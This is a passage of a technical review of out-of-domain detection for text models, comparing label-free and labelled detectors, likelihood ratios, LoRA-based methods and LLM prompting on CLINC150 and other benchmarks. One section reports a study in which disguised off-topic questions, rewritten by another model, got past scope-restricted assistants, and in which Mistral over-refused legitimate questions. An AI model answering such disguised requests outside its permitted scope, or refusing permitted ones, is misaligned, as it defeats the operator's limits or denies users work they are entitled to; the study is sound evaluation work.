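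| Dataset | Clustering and contrastive learning: AUROC, % | FPR95, % | Detector trained on labels: AUROC, % | FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 99.0 | 4.1 | 99.8 | 0.8 |
| SNIPS | 96.3 | 14.5 | 97.8 | 12.0 |
| CLINC150 | 90.2 | 41.7 | 98.2 | 9.2 |

The label-free method is competitive on the first two datasets, but on CLINC150 it accepts more than four times as many OOD queries. SNIPS has only seven intents, two of which served as OOD data, while CLINC150 has 150 in-domain intents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more when there are many classes. It is probably also harder for a clustering algorithm to recover 150 groups than five.

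The 90.2% is well above the 84.4% that Xu and colleagues reached on CLINC150 in 2021 with IMLM and BCAD. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues used the same data split for all the methods they reran, but that split may differ from the one Xu and colleagues used.

An image study shows more closely what the clusters add. Chen, Gui and Fan (2023), in *Cluster-aware Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a network on unlabelled photographs from CIFAR-10, first with the contrastive loss alone for 1,000 epochs. For another 1,000 epochs they added two terms based on k-means clusters. One pulls each image towards the centre of its cluster and away from other centres, and the other pulls together images in the same cluster. The total loss is

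L = (1 − λ) L_contrastive + λ (L_centre + L_instance) / 2.

With the same anomaly score, clustering raised AUROC over plain contrastive learning by 0.2 to 2.9 points on all seven OOD collections. On the hardest collection, blends of CIFAR-10 images, AUROC rose from 85.9% to 87.2%. The experiments used 10 clusters, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10. A developer with unlabelled customer messages wouldn't know how many clusters to use.

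### Adapting large language models

For a model that predicts the next token, the equivalent of IMLM is to continue that prediction on the in-domain texts. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 2 and Mistral, using no labels. They then scored each text by how much less probable it was under the fine-tuned model than under the original one:

I(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_tuned(x).

Training makes in-domain texts more probable, so their scores are low. The original model serves much the same purpose as the public sentences in BCAD, because it represents text in general. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this score reached an AUROC of 99.4% on ROSTD, 99.3% on SNIPS and 91.7% on CLINC150, slightly better than clustering and contrastive learning on all three. The 13-billion version did no better on CLINC150 (91.5%). The detector uses word probabilities rather than hidden states, so these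 results don't show whether the training improved the hidden states for a distance-based score.

Developers often adapt large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. Given the layer's input v, the adapter first computes a short vector, Av. Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used this vector to detect out-of-domain inputs in *LoRA-BAM*, with a Qwen2.5 model of half a billion parameters. Their adapters had rank 32, so Av has 32 coordinates. A covariance matrix for 32 coordinates has 528 free entries, compared with 295,296 for BERT's 768.

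Wu and colleagues trained the adapter on medical exam questions with their answers. This is a borderline case of unlabelled training, because the answers add information to the text but aren't class labels. They grouped the vectors of the training questions with k-means and drew a box around each cluster, bounded by the cluster's smallest and largest values in each coordinate. They then moved each side outward by a multiple of the cluster's standard deviation in that coordinate, choosing the multiple so that the detector accepted 95% of held-out in-domain questions. The detector flags any question that falls outside all the boxes.

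In a second version, the training loss also included the distance between each question's vector and that of a paraphrase written by another language model. This term needs no labels. The table shows the share of questions each detector rejected.

| Share rejected, % | Paraphrased medical questions (lower is better) | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
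| Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 6 | 24 | 52 | 35 | 81 | 97 |
| Mahalanobis, paraphrase training | 7 | 25 | 49 | 35 | 96 | 77 |
| Boxes, paraphrase training | 3 | 55 | 58 | 91 | 95 | 84 |

Paraphrase training made almost no difference to how well the Mahalanobis distance worked on the three subjects close to medicine. It helped with law about as much as it hurt with computer science. The boxes depended much more on paraphrase training. After ordinary training, even the widest boxes rejected 9% of the paraphrased medical questions but only 22% to 55% of the others.

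Each OOD subject had only 100 questions, so a rejection rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points. Wu and colleagues also say they used few random seeds. They give no results for the model before adaptation, so the experiment can't show whether training the adapter improved detection. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so that comparison would only require switching the adapter off and computing the distance using the same layer's hidden states.

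## How do these detectors compare with ones that use labels, word probabilities or prompts?

Many developers have more to work with than unlabelled texts and hidden states, such as an intent label for every text, access to the probabilities a language model gives to words, or a written description of what the system should handle. CLINC150 allows a fairly direct comparison with detectors that use labels or word probabilities. The studies of prompting below used other data, so the comparison with prompt-based detectors is looser.

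### Confidence and distance after training on labels

A classifier computes a number aₖ, the logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(aₖ/τ) / ∑ⱼ exp(aⱼ/τ).

The temperature τ is normally 1. The maximum softmax probability method, described earlier, uses the negative of the largest probability as its anomaly score.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the classes' logits. Logits of 2, 0 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.79, and so do logits of 12, 10 and 10. The largest probability therefore doesn't measure how well the text fits the classes overall.

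In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) trained several classifiers on CLINC150's intent labels. They scored test queries by maximum softmax probability or Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Detector trained on intent labels | AUROC, % | AUOUT, % | FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|---|
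| Word counts, softmax | 91.5 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| Convolutional network, softmax | 94.1 | 80.8 | 24.4 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 76.2 | 27.8 |
| RoBERTa, softmax | 97.1 | 91.2 | 12.5 |
| BERT-base, Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 88.6 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 94.5 | 7.3 |

On this test, labels helped more than a pre-trained transformer. The classifier in the top row was trained with labels and uses only word counts, but its AUROC is 7 points higher than the best MDF result, the 84.4% that RoBERTa reached after IMLM and BCAD.

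The test splits in this study are the same size as those in the 2021 study that introduced MDF. BERT-base is the safest model for comparison because both studies used it. Its AUROC is 97.3% with labels. Without labels, MDF scores 76.7% on the frozen model, which is 20.6 points lower, and 82.1% after tuning with IMLM and BCAD, which is 15.2 points lower.

Labels can help by shaping the encoder during training and by supplying a mean for each class. Podolskiy and colleagues replaced the class means with a single mean for all in-domain queries on their fine-tuned encoder. This made little difference to detection, and the single mean held up better with less training data. Nearly all the benefit of labels must therefore come from training the encoder.

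Fine-tuning seems to separate the classes and cluster each class's queries tightly around their mean. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two class means was about 0, so the means were roughly at right angles to each other, while the similarity between a query and its own class mean averaged 0.96. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning. The 150 class means cover at most 150 directions, far fewer than the model's hidden states have, and in-domain queries hardly vary in the others. The Mahalanobis distance gives these low-variance directions more weight than the Euclidean distance does, which fits the finding that every version of the Mahalanobis distance beat the Euclidean distance by a wide margin.

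Even the best of these detectors makes mistakes when an OOD query is close in meaning to a supported intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message".

### Training for compact classes

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, tried to pack each class more tightly than ordinary classifier training does. For each text i in a training batch, they added two terms to the classification loss:

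- the average of ‖hᵢ − hₚ‖² over the other texts p of the same class;
- the average of max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − hₙ‖²) over the texts n of other classes.

Here h is a text's vector just before the classification layer, and ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. The second term separates texts of different classes until they are further apart than any same-class pair.

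They trained RoBERTa-large on four datasets in turn and tested it on texts from other corpora. The table gives the average AUROC and, after the slash, the average FPR95.

| Training | Softmax, % | Mahalanobis, % |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 94.1 / 35.0 | 98.5 / 7.3 |
| With supervised contrastive loss | 90.4 / 46.3 | 98.3 / 10.5 |
| With the margin loss above | 93.0 / 33.7 | 99.5 / 1.7 |

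Switching from softmax to the Mahalanobis distance helped much more than changing the loss. Zhou and colleagues also tried the energy score, −log ∑ₖ exp(aₖ), which differs between the two sets of logits in the earlier example. With ordinary training its average AUROC was 94.0%, no better than softmax, so losing the information that softmax discards was not the main problem.

They estimated the means and covariance matrix from validation texts, which avoids training scores being too low. But SST-2 has only 872 validation sentences and RoBERTa-large's representations have 1,024 coordinates, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. They used a pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction in which the validation texts don't vary. The AUROC with SST-2 as in-domain data was still 99.9%, which suggests that the OOD texts also deviated in directions that the pseudo-inverse keeps.

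In cross-corpus tests, a detector may not need labels at all. With 20 Newsgroups as in-domain data and RTE as OOD data, Zhang and colleagues list an FPR95 of 31.2% for the method of Zhou and colleagues. The nearest-neighbour score on a frozen RoBERTa had an FPR95 of 0% on the same pair.

Zhou and colleagues tested same-domain detection by holding out one class of a dataset as OOD. Their best AUROC was 76.6% on a six-class question dataset and 78.5% on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 73.7% and 76.4% for softmax alone. Labels therefore don't guarantee good same-domain detection, and they may help more than usual on CLINC150 because it has so many classes.

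### Why can fluent OOD text get a high probability?

A model that predicts the next token also gives a probability to a whole text, the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

The simplest anomaly score is −log p(x). Dividing it by the token count T gives the average per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. This kind of detector needs only word probabilities, not labels or hidden states.

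Detectors that use word probabilities can fail because a text can be highly probable without being typical. Suppose an in-domain source produces strings of ten letters, where each letter is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. A typical string has seven As and three Bs, and any one such string has a probability of about 0.2%. The string of ten As has a probability of 2.8%, higher than any other string. If an out-of-domain source produces only As, a detector based on probability will rate all its strings as more normal than a typical in-domain string.

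Fluent sentences made of common words are easy to predict, like the string of As, and a model trained on in-domain text can still predict ordinary English. Length adds to the problem if the score is −log p(x). If every token has a probability of 0.1, a 20-token sentence has a log-probability of −46 and a 200-token post has −461, so the short sentence looks far more normal regardless of its content.

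Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case of this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With long newsgroup posts as in-domain data and short film-review sentences as OOD data, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Reversing the score wouldn't work in general, because the AUROC was 75.5% with longer film reviews as OOD data.

### Comparing two models' probabilities

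A likelihood ratio corrects for how predictable a text is in general. If we knew the distributions of both in-domain and OOD texts, the best possible score would be p_OOD(x) / p_in(x), by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In the letter example, this ratio is 1/0.028 ≈ 35 for the string of ten As and 0 for any string that contains a B.

In practice, p_OOD is unknown. Using the likelihood alone amounts to assuming that all token sequences are equally probable OOD inputs. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that OOD inputs are ordinary human language, which they represent with the original language model. Comparing its probabilities with the fine-tuned version's raised the AUROC from 0.8% to 100% in the newsgroup test, and from 82.1% to 91.7% on CLINC150.

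The assumption fails for some inputs. When the OOD inputs were spam text messages, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 96.0% and the ratio only 86.6%. Spammers misspell words to get past filters, and because misspellings are improbable under both models, the ratio cancels much of their effect. On the Enron emails, the ratio did much better than the likelihood (99.1% against 72.1%).

The ratio also performs poorly on short questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to general-knowledge questions using a model fine-tuned on legal text, the AUROC was 24.6%. They then had the model answer each question and applied the ratio to the answer alone, which raised the AUROC to 90.8%. For a mathematics model tested on the same questions, the gain was smaller, from 21.4% to 63.8%. Scoring the answer helps because a specialised model often gives strange answers outside its field, such as a needless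 calculation in reply to a factual question. But the system has to generate an answer before it can reject the question.

This approach may not need large models. An older version by Gangal and colleagues compared two small recurrent networks, one trained on in-domain text and the other on a noisy copy of it. Podolskiy and colleagues reran this method on CLINC150 and got an AUROC of 91.4%, about the same as the Llama 2 ratio. Zhang and colleagues got 88.3% when they reran work by Gangal and colleagues, so a difference of two or three points between methods in different papers means little.

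### Word probabilities against hidden states in the same model

*Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* provides the cleanest comparison between word probabilities and MDF. It applies both to GPT-2 small, a next-token model about the size of BERT. On the CLINC150 split used for MDF, MDF with further in-domain training reached an AUROC of 72.0%, while the average negative log-probability per token from a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 89.8%. MDF may do worse because it averages the token vectors before scoring, while the word-probability score evaluates each token in its context.

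The researchers suspected that pre-training could also harm detection, because GPT-2 may already have learned to predict text like the OOD inputs. A model trained only on in-domain text avoids this, but it never learns from broader text which sentences are related in meaning. Their method, knowledge distillation, tries to combine the two. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the in-domain texts. This is the teacher.
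2. Train a new model, the student, on the same texts from random initial weights. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities and some of its hidden states.
3. Score each new text by its average negative log-probability per token under the student.

For the next-token probabilities, the loss is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

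L_pred = (1/T) ∑ₜ KL(p_teacher(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p_student(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)).

To match the hidden states, training applies a learned linear transformation and then compares each student vector at layers 3 to 9 with the teacher's vectors for the same token. It moves the student vector towards the two closest teacher vectors.

The table compares the results with those of the BERT detector from Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses labels. The false-alarm column gives FAR95, the share of in-domain queries that each detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD queries.

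| Detector | CLINC150: AUROC, % | CLINC150: AUOUT, % | CLINC150: false alarms, % | SST: AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDF after IMLM, BERT (rerun) | 77.5 | 39.2 | 65.9 | 96.8 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 89.8 | 62.4 | 33.8 | 92.7 |
| Same architecture, no pre-training | 91.7 | 68.8 | 28.3 | 96.6 |
| Distilled student | 92.5 | 70.9 | 27.2 | 98.0 |
| BERT-base, Mahalanobis, trained on labels | 97.3 | 88.6 | 10.9 | – |

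The model without pre-training did better than the fine-tuned one on both tests, although CLINC150 has only 15,000 short training queries. Starting the student from GPT-2's pre-trained weights instead of random ones lowered its AUROC on SST from 98.0% to 94.1%. Both results support the researchers' suspicion about pre-training, at least for a detector that uses word probabilities.

Using word probabilities also narrows the gap between detectors with and without labels. The student's AUROC on CLINC150 is 4.8 points below that of the labelled BERT detector. When Zhang and colleagues reran all the methods on one shared split, the Llama 2 ratio was 6.5 points below the method of Podolskiy and colleagues. Much of the 15-to-21-point gap found earlier therefore comes from how MDF scores the texts, not from the lack of labels. The difference is still large in practice, because at the threshold in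 the table the student raises more than twice as many false alarms as the labelled detector.

MDF does better than the student on some longer texts. With science and technology articles from AG News as in-domain data and other news topics as OOD, MDF had an AUROC of 85.9% and the student had 85.1%. The researchers suggest that average word probabilities are less stable on AG News because article length varies more. But with business articles as in-domain data, the student had 92.4% and MDF had 90.1%.

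### Probabilities of the model's own output

Some systems provide only probabilities for the text they generate. Hofmann and colleagues tested probability-based scores, such as perplexity and entropy, on the news-summarisation model they used to evaluate AP-OOD, their attention-based pooling method. Perplexity measures how improbable the generated summary is, while entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs.

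| Score on generated summaries | Mean AUROC, % | Mean FPR95, % |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.75 | 63.21 |
| Entropy | 79.30 | 56.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.04 | 41.51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.49 | 38.98 |

Hidden states are clearly better here. Perplexity had an AUROC of 41.7% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which is worse than chance. This may be partly because a stock phrase can be highly probable even when the model has failed to summarise the article. Hofmann and colleagues mention an earlier observation that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted".

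This result is consistent with the CLINC150 results, because those scores measured how well a model trained on in-domain text predicted the input, while the probability of an output mainly measures the model's confidence in its wording. Output probabilities can still work better than hidden states. In the translation test described earlier, the word-probability baseline had a lower mean FPR95 than the nearest-neighbour score.

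### Asking a language model

A developer can also ask a large language model whether an input is in scope. This requires no access to weights or probabilities, but the developer has to describe the domain. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt explains the task, lists the possible intents, defines an out-of-scope label and specifies the output format. It also includes the preceding conversation and the message to classify.

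Lei and colleagues wrote more detailed prompts for their special-purpose assistants. Each prompt described the behaviour the assistant should allow or refuse, and also gave the assistant's role, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal and examples.

Qwen-3 (235 billion parameters), which refused nearly all plainly off-topic questions, did much worse on disguised ones. Lei and colleagues had another model rewrite each off-topic question to look on-topic while still asking for the same thing. Qwen-3 refused only 28.7% of the rewritten questions in English, Llama-3.3 (70 billion) 4.2%, and GPT-OSS (120 billion) 35.8%. Mistral (24 billion) refused 76.4% but also rejected many legitimate questions. Prompts that directed the model back to its instructions helped, with a reported improvement of 41% for Llama-3.3.

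Hidden-state detectors might not do better on disguised questions. In a two-dimensional plot for one of the assistants, the disguised questions lay closer to the in-domain ones than the originals did. But a developer can adjust a hidden-state detector's threshold. A prompt usually returns only a decision, so a developer who finds Mistral too strict has to rewrite the prompt and test it again.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting on 6,492 real messages to a deployed dialogue system with 42 intents. A small classifier trained with labels first picked the three most likely intents. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) was then given descriptions of these three and either chose one or classified the message as out of scope.

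When the language model handled every message without further training, it caught 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Fine-tuning raised this to 69.8% without using any real out-of-scope messages. The fine-tuning data contained only five messages per intent, and each appeared twice, once with its correct intent among the options and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". Before and after fine-tuning, only about half of the messages the model flagged were really out of scope.

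The full system sends a message to the language model only if the small classifier's hidden state has a high EC-NNK-Means score, the soft-clustering score described earlier. On the same messages, the system's F1 score, which covers both intents and out-of-scope detection, fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as the share sent to the untuned language model rose from a small fraction to all of them. With the tuned model, F1 stayed between 0.850 and 0.857. At least for a model of this size, prompting without tuning worked less well than training on in-domain data.

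Larger models did better on three public chatbot datasets. Zaera and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.566 for a prompted Mistral-7B, 0.745 for a prompted Claude 3 Haiku and 0.761 for their own tuned system. The prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, argue that methods based on large language models are difficult to train and deploy. They instead fit boundaries around several clusters of vectors from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and report better detection than their baselines on CLINC150 and two other intent datasets.

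Neither Lei and colleagues nor Zaera and colleagues compared prompting with a fully label-free detector on the same queries. So only the CLINC150 figures in the table below can be compared with each other, though the Llama 2 figure may come from a different split.

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Result | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDF on frozen BERT | Unlabelled in-domain texts | Weights | CLINC150 AUROC 76.7% | 2021 |
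| MDF on BERT after IMLM and BCAD | Unlabelled in-domain texts, public text | Weights, with training | CLINC150 AUROC 82.1% | 2021 |
| Maximum softmax probability, RoBERTa (Podolskiy and colleagues) | Labelled in-domain texts | Weights for training, then class probabilities | CLINC150 AUROC 97.1% | 2021 |
| Mahalanobis on fine-tuned BERT-base (Podolskiy and colleagues) | Labelled in-domain texts | Weights, with training | CLINC150 AUROC 97.3% | 2021 |
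| Margin loss and Mahalanobis (Zhou and colleagues) | Labelled in-domain texts | Weights, with training | Average AUROC 99.5% across corpora, below 80% on new classes | 2021 |
| Distilled student (*Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation*) | Unlabelled in-domain texts | Weights for training, then word probabilities | CLINC150 AUROC 92.5% | 2022 |
| Likelihood ratio, Llama 2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Unlabelled in-domain texts | Weights for training, then word probabilities from two models | CLINC150 AUROC 91.7% | 2025 |
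| Perplexity of generated summaries (Hofmann and colleagues) | In-domain texts for the threshold only | Word probabilities | Mean AUROC 63.75% on summarisation | 2026 |
| Prompt with a role description, Qwen-3 (Lei and colleagues) | Written description of the domain | Text only | Refused 99.3% of plain and 28.7% of disguised off-topic questions | 2025 |
| Prompt with three candidate intents, untuned Llama 3.1 (Zaera and colleagues) | Intent descriptions, plus labelled texts for the classifier | Text only for the language model | Caught 40.3% of out-of-scope messages | 2025 |

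## Do the methods work on current large language models?

Most of the hidden-state results so far come from BERT and RoBERTa, whose base versions have little more than 100 million parameters. Current assistants run on decoder-only models that have billions of parameters and were trained to predict the next token. Their hidden states differ from BERT's in ways that affect both the pooling and the distance calculation.

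### What changes in a decoder-only model?

A token's hidden state in BERT depends on the whole text, but in a decoder-only model it depends only on that token and the ones before it.

This weakens the token average for texts that begin like in-domain ones. If each word is one token, the algebra question from the banking example, "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable", has 13 hidden states. In a decoder-only model, the first six are the same as those for the banking message "can you tell me how to move money between accounts", so only the other seven can help identify the question as out of domain. In BERT, all 13 would differ from those of the banking message.

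One remedy is to weight each token by its position, so that token s counts s times as much as the first. The six shared tokens then contribute 21/91, or 23%, of the pooled vector instead of 46%. Using only the last token's hidden state removes their direct contribution.

The vectors are also larger. Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, has hidden states of 2,560 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 3,278,080 free entries, 11 times as many as BERT's. For Gaussian vectors and CLINC150's 15,000 training queries, the earlier formula for training scores predicts that squared distances will be about 21% higher for new in-domain queries than for training queries, compared with 5% higher for BERT. A developer who sets the threshold on training texts would get many more false alarms with the larger model.

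The pre-training text of a large model covers most topics a user could raise. This can hurt detectors based on word probabilities, because the model also predicts out-of-domain text well. It may help detectors based on hidden states, because more detailed representations of topics such as algebra and banking are easier to tell apart.

### What counts as in-domain for a general-purpose assistant?

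A bank can collect messages about banking as its in-domain data, but a general-purpose assistant is not limited to one subject. If the developer samples from everything users ask, the sample will contain recipes, tax questions and computer code, and few ordinary requests will be out-of-domain. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of only 67.8% in the Pythia experiment described earlier, which came close to this situation.

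The developer therefore has to choose a narrower collection. It could contain prompts for one special-purpose assistant built on the general model, which makes the task the same as for the bank. It could contain the prompts used to test the model, so that a flag means the test results may not apply to the new input, even if the model answers it well. Or it could contain only prompts the developer considers safe, in the hope that harmful ones will look unusual. Most of the evidence for large models concerns the first and third choices.

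### The Mahalanobis distance on frozen Qwen3

Barkley and colleagues tested a single Mahalanobis distance on token averages from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. As in their BERT experiment, they used CLINC150 and SST and compared the distance with their own detector, ReSCOPED.

| Frozen model | CLINC150 AUROC, %: Mahalanobis | CLINC150 AUROC, %: ReSCOPED | SST AUROC, %: Mahalanobis | SST AUROC, %: ReSCOPED |
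|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 81.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 85.6 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3 | 90.0 | 95.1 | 94.9 |

On CLINC150, the larger models are clearly better. An AUROC near 90% on this test has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters could be partly chance, but the gain from 1.7 to 4 billion is too large to be explained by chance. AUOUT, the more demanding measure on this dataset, rises from 44.7% with BERT to 68.3% with the largest Qwen3. The best tuned model from the 2021 study, RoBERTa tuned with both IMLM and BCAD, reached an AUROC of 84.4% and an AUOUT of 59.9%, so a frozen 2025 model with one simple distance now does better.

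Barkley and colleagues go further, claiming that frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. This claim is too strong for language. Their CLINC150 comparison includes no detector trained on intent labels, and BERT-base trained on those labels had already reached 97.3% in Podolskiy and colleagues' study. The distilled student, a label-free model about the size of BERT, had reached 92.5%.

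On SST, the Mahalanobis distance works no better with larger models, and all three Qwen3 models score below BERT. The comparison also omits the best result from a frozen model, the 99.8% that Xu and colleagues obtained in 2021 by applying MDF to RoBERTa. That detector misordered about one pair of in-domain and OOD texts in 500, while the best Qwen3 detector misorders about one in 20. SST is a cross-corpus test, in which style alone distinguishes most OOD texts from in-domain ones, and a small model may already represent style well enough.

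The cause of the gain on CLINC150 is also unclear, because Qwen3 differs from BERT in training data, training task and vocabulary as well as size. Comparing the three Qwen3 models with each other is a fairer test of size, but there are only three of them, all from one family.

### How does ReSCOPED measure typicality?

ReSCOPED computes T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where s and κ are the slope and curvature of the in-domain density near z. It flags texts whose value of T is rare among in-domain texts.

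To estimate s, Barkley and colleagues add random noise of size σ to the in-domain vectors and train a network of about 8 million parameters to recover the originals. If ẑ is the network's estimate of the clean vector behind z, then

s(z) = (ẑ − z) / σ².

The network's correction to a noisy vector, ẑ − z, points towards regions where in-domain vectors are more common. The detector is sensitive to fine detail when σ is small, but increasing σ blurs the differences between texts.

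The curvature is κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)). The trace sums how quickly each component of s changes with its own coordinate. Computing all 2,560 terms would be slow, so ReSCOPED estimates the trace instead. It draws a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes vᵀ∇s(z)v, which equals the trace on average.

The last step turns T into an anomaly score. Each of the n in-domain texts contributes a small Gaussian curve centred on its own value Tᵢ, and the average of these curves is a density p(T). The score is

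I(x) = −log p(T(z)).

The best values of σ were in a similar range for image and language models. Barkley and colleagues take this to mean that information useful for detection appears at a similar level of detail in many transformers, but they don't claim this for models they did not test.

### Does the choice of detector matter less as models grow?

Their main claim is that larger models make the choice between the two detectors unimportant. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance leads by 17.5 points with the smallest Qwen3, 5.8 with the middle one and 0.2 with the largest. RoBERTa's 99.8% shows that both detectors still had room to improve, so the gap didn't narrow just because they reached the maximum score.

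On CLINC150, the two detectors differ by 0.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.6 at the middle size and 0.3 at 4 billion, so the gap does not narrow as Qwen3 grows. The evidence for a narrowing gap in language therefore comes from one dataset. The noise setting could also explain that narrowing, because ReSCOPED used the same amount of noise for every model, which may suit the largest Qwen3 better than the smaller ones.

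Of the paper's 59 combinations of model and test, 51 use image models and eight use language models. The most convincing evidence comes from DINOv3, a family of image models pre-trained without labels, tested on two image collections that are hard to tell from the in-domain photographs. The average gap between the detectors fell from 9.3 points for the small model to 3.7 for the medium and 0.5 for the large, and the Mahalanobis distance's score improved from 70.7% to 88.7%. These scores are far enough below 100% that the detectors could still have differed, so their agreement probably reflects the representation.

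Even so, two detectors can agree while others perform much worse, and Barkley and colleagues list this as an open question. A benchmark with more detectors better shows how much the choice of detector matters.

### Many embeddings and many detectors

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) compared ten detectors on 33 embeddings. An embedding here is the single vector that a model and a pooling method produce for a text. The older models were BERT and GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. The newer ones were LLaMA-2 (7 billion parameters), LLaMA-3 (8 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and three embedding models that OpenAI offers as a service.

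The open models Xiao and Fan used were decoders modified by LLM2Vec, a project that lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones and then trains each model further. One version was further trained only to predict masked tokens. The other two also had contrastive training, which gives related texts similar embeddings. One of these was trained without labels and the other with labelled pairs of texts. Those labels don't come from the in-domain data, so a detector built on these embeddings still counts as label-free here.

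The benchmark has 12 tests built from eight classification datasets. One class or group of classes typically serves as in-domain data and another as OOD. The tests include psychology abstracts against those from other sciences, legitimate text messages against spam, and encyclopaedia entries of one type against those of four other types. Two tests use favourable film reviews as in-domain data and unfavourable ones as OOD.

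The table shows the AUROC averaged over all tests and all ten detectors. For comparison, averaging over tokens gives 67.7% with BERT and 66.1% with GloVe.

| Further training | LLaMA-2: token average | LLaMA-2: last token | LLaMA-3: token average | LLaMA-3: last token | Mistral: token average | Mistral: last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens only | 62.7 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 76.2 |
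| Contrastive, no labels | 73.9 | 79.8 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 69.1 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, labelled pairs | 78.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 79.3 |

LLaMA-2 without contrastive training does worse than BERT and even GloVe, although it has about 20 times as many parameters as the BERT version in this benchmark, so using a large model is not enough. With contrastive training on labelled pairs, its score rises by 15 to 20 points. The last token's representation works better than the average over all tokens in six of the nine comparisons, but this may not hold for an ordinary decoder, because every token in these models can use the whole text.

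Xiao and Fan also report that deep-learning detectors have no advantage over simpler ones when the embeddings come from large models, but the evidence depends on how the embedding is chosen. In the next table, the autoencoder is a network that compresses and reconstructs each vector, and its score is the reconstruction error. Local outlier factor compares the density of points around a text with the density around its neighbours. PCA measures how much of a vector lies outside the main directions of the in-domain data, and ECOD scores each coordinate separately.

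| Detector | Average AUROC over all embeddings, % | AUROC with the best embedding for each test, % |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 77.7 | 90.7 |
| One-class SVM | 74.7 | 89.7 |
| Autoencoder (deep) | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 78.3 | 88.2 |
| PCA | 71.7 | 85.9 |
| Deep SVDD (deep) | 70.1 | 85.0 |
| ECOD | 63.1 | 81.0 |

The claim is based on the last column, where nearest neighbours and the one-class SVM do slightly better than the autoencoder. But choosing the best embedding for each test, as that column does, requires known OOD texts. When results are averaged over all embeddings, the autoencoder does 1.2 points better than nearest neighbours. It is safer to conclude that the deep detectors bring little or no benefit, and that Deep SVDD does worse than most of the simple methods on either measure.

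A rough comparison of these averages suggests that the choice of embedding matters somewhat more than the choice of detector. Average AUROC ranges from about 61% to 81% across embeddings and from 63% to 79% across detectors. A poor detector can still cancel most of the benefit of a good embedding. The agreement between ReSCOPED and the Mahalanobis distance on Qwen3 therefore can't be a general rule for detectors on large models.

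The benchmark doesn't include the Mahalanobis distance, which would need heavy regularisation on some of the tests. For example, the text-message test has only 3,000 training texts, fewer than the 4,096 coordinates in the open models' embeddings.

To help developers choose an embedding, Xiao and Fan show that the scores for different embeddings and detectors follow a regular pattern, so a few measurements on a new dataset can predict the rest. Each measurement needs OOD examples, so a developer with only in-domain data can't use the method.

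### What embeddings miss and prompts can catch

On the longer IMDB film reviews, no embedding averages more than 56.5% across the detectors. Only the writer's opinion of the film separates in-domain reviews from out-of-domain ones, and nothing makes a detector without labels give that difference more weight than genre or length. Nearest neighbours with the best embedding reaches 73.4%, so some embeddings contain usable information about sentiment, and strict label blindness doesn't apply to them.

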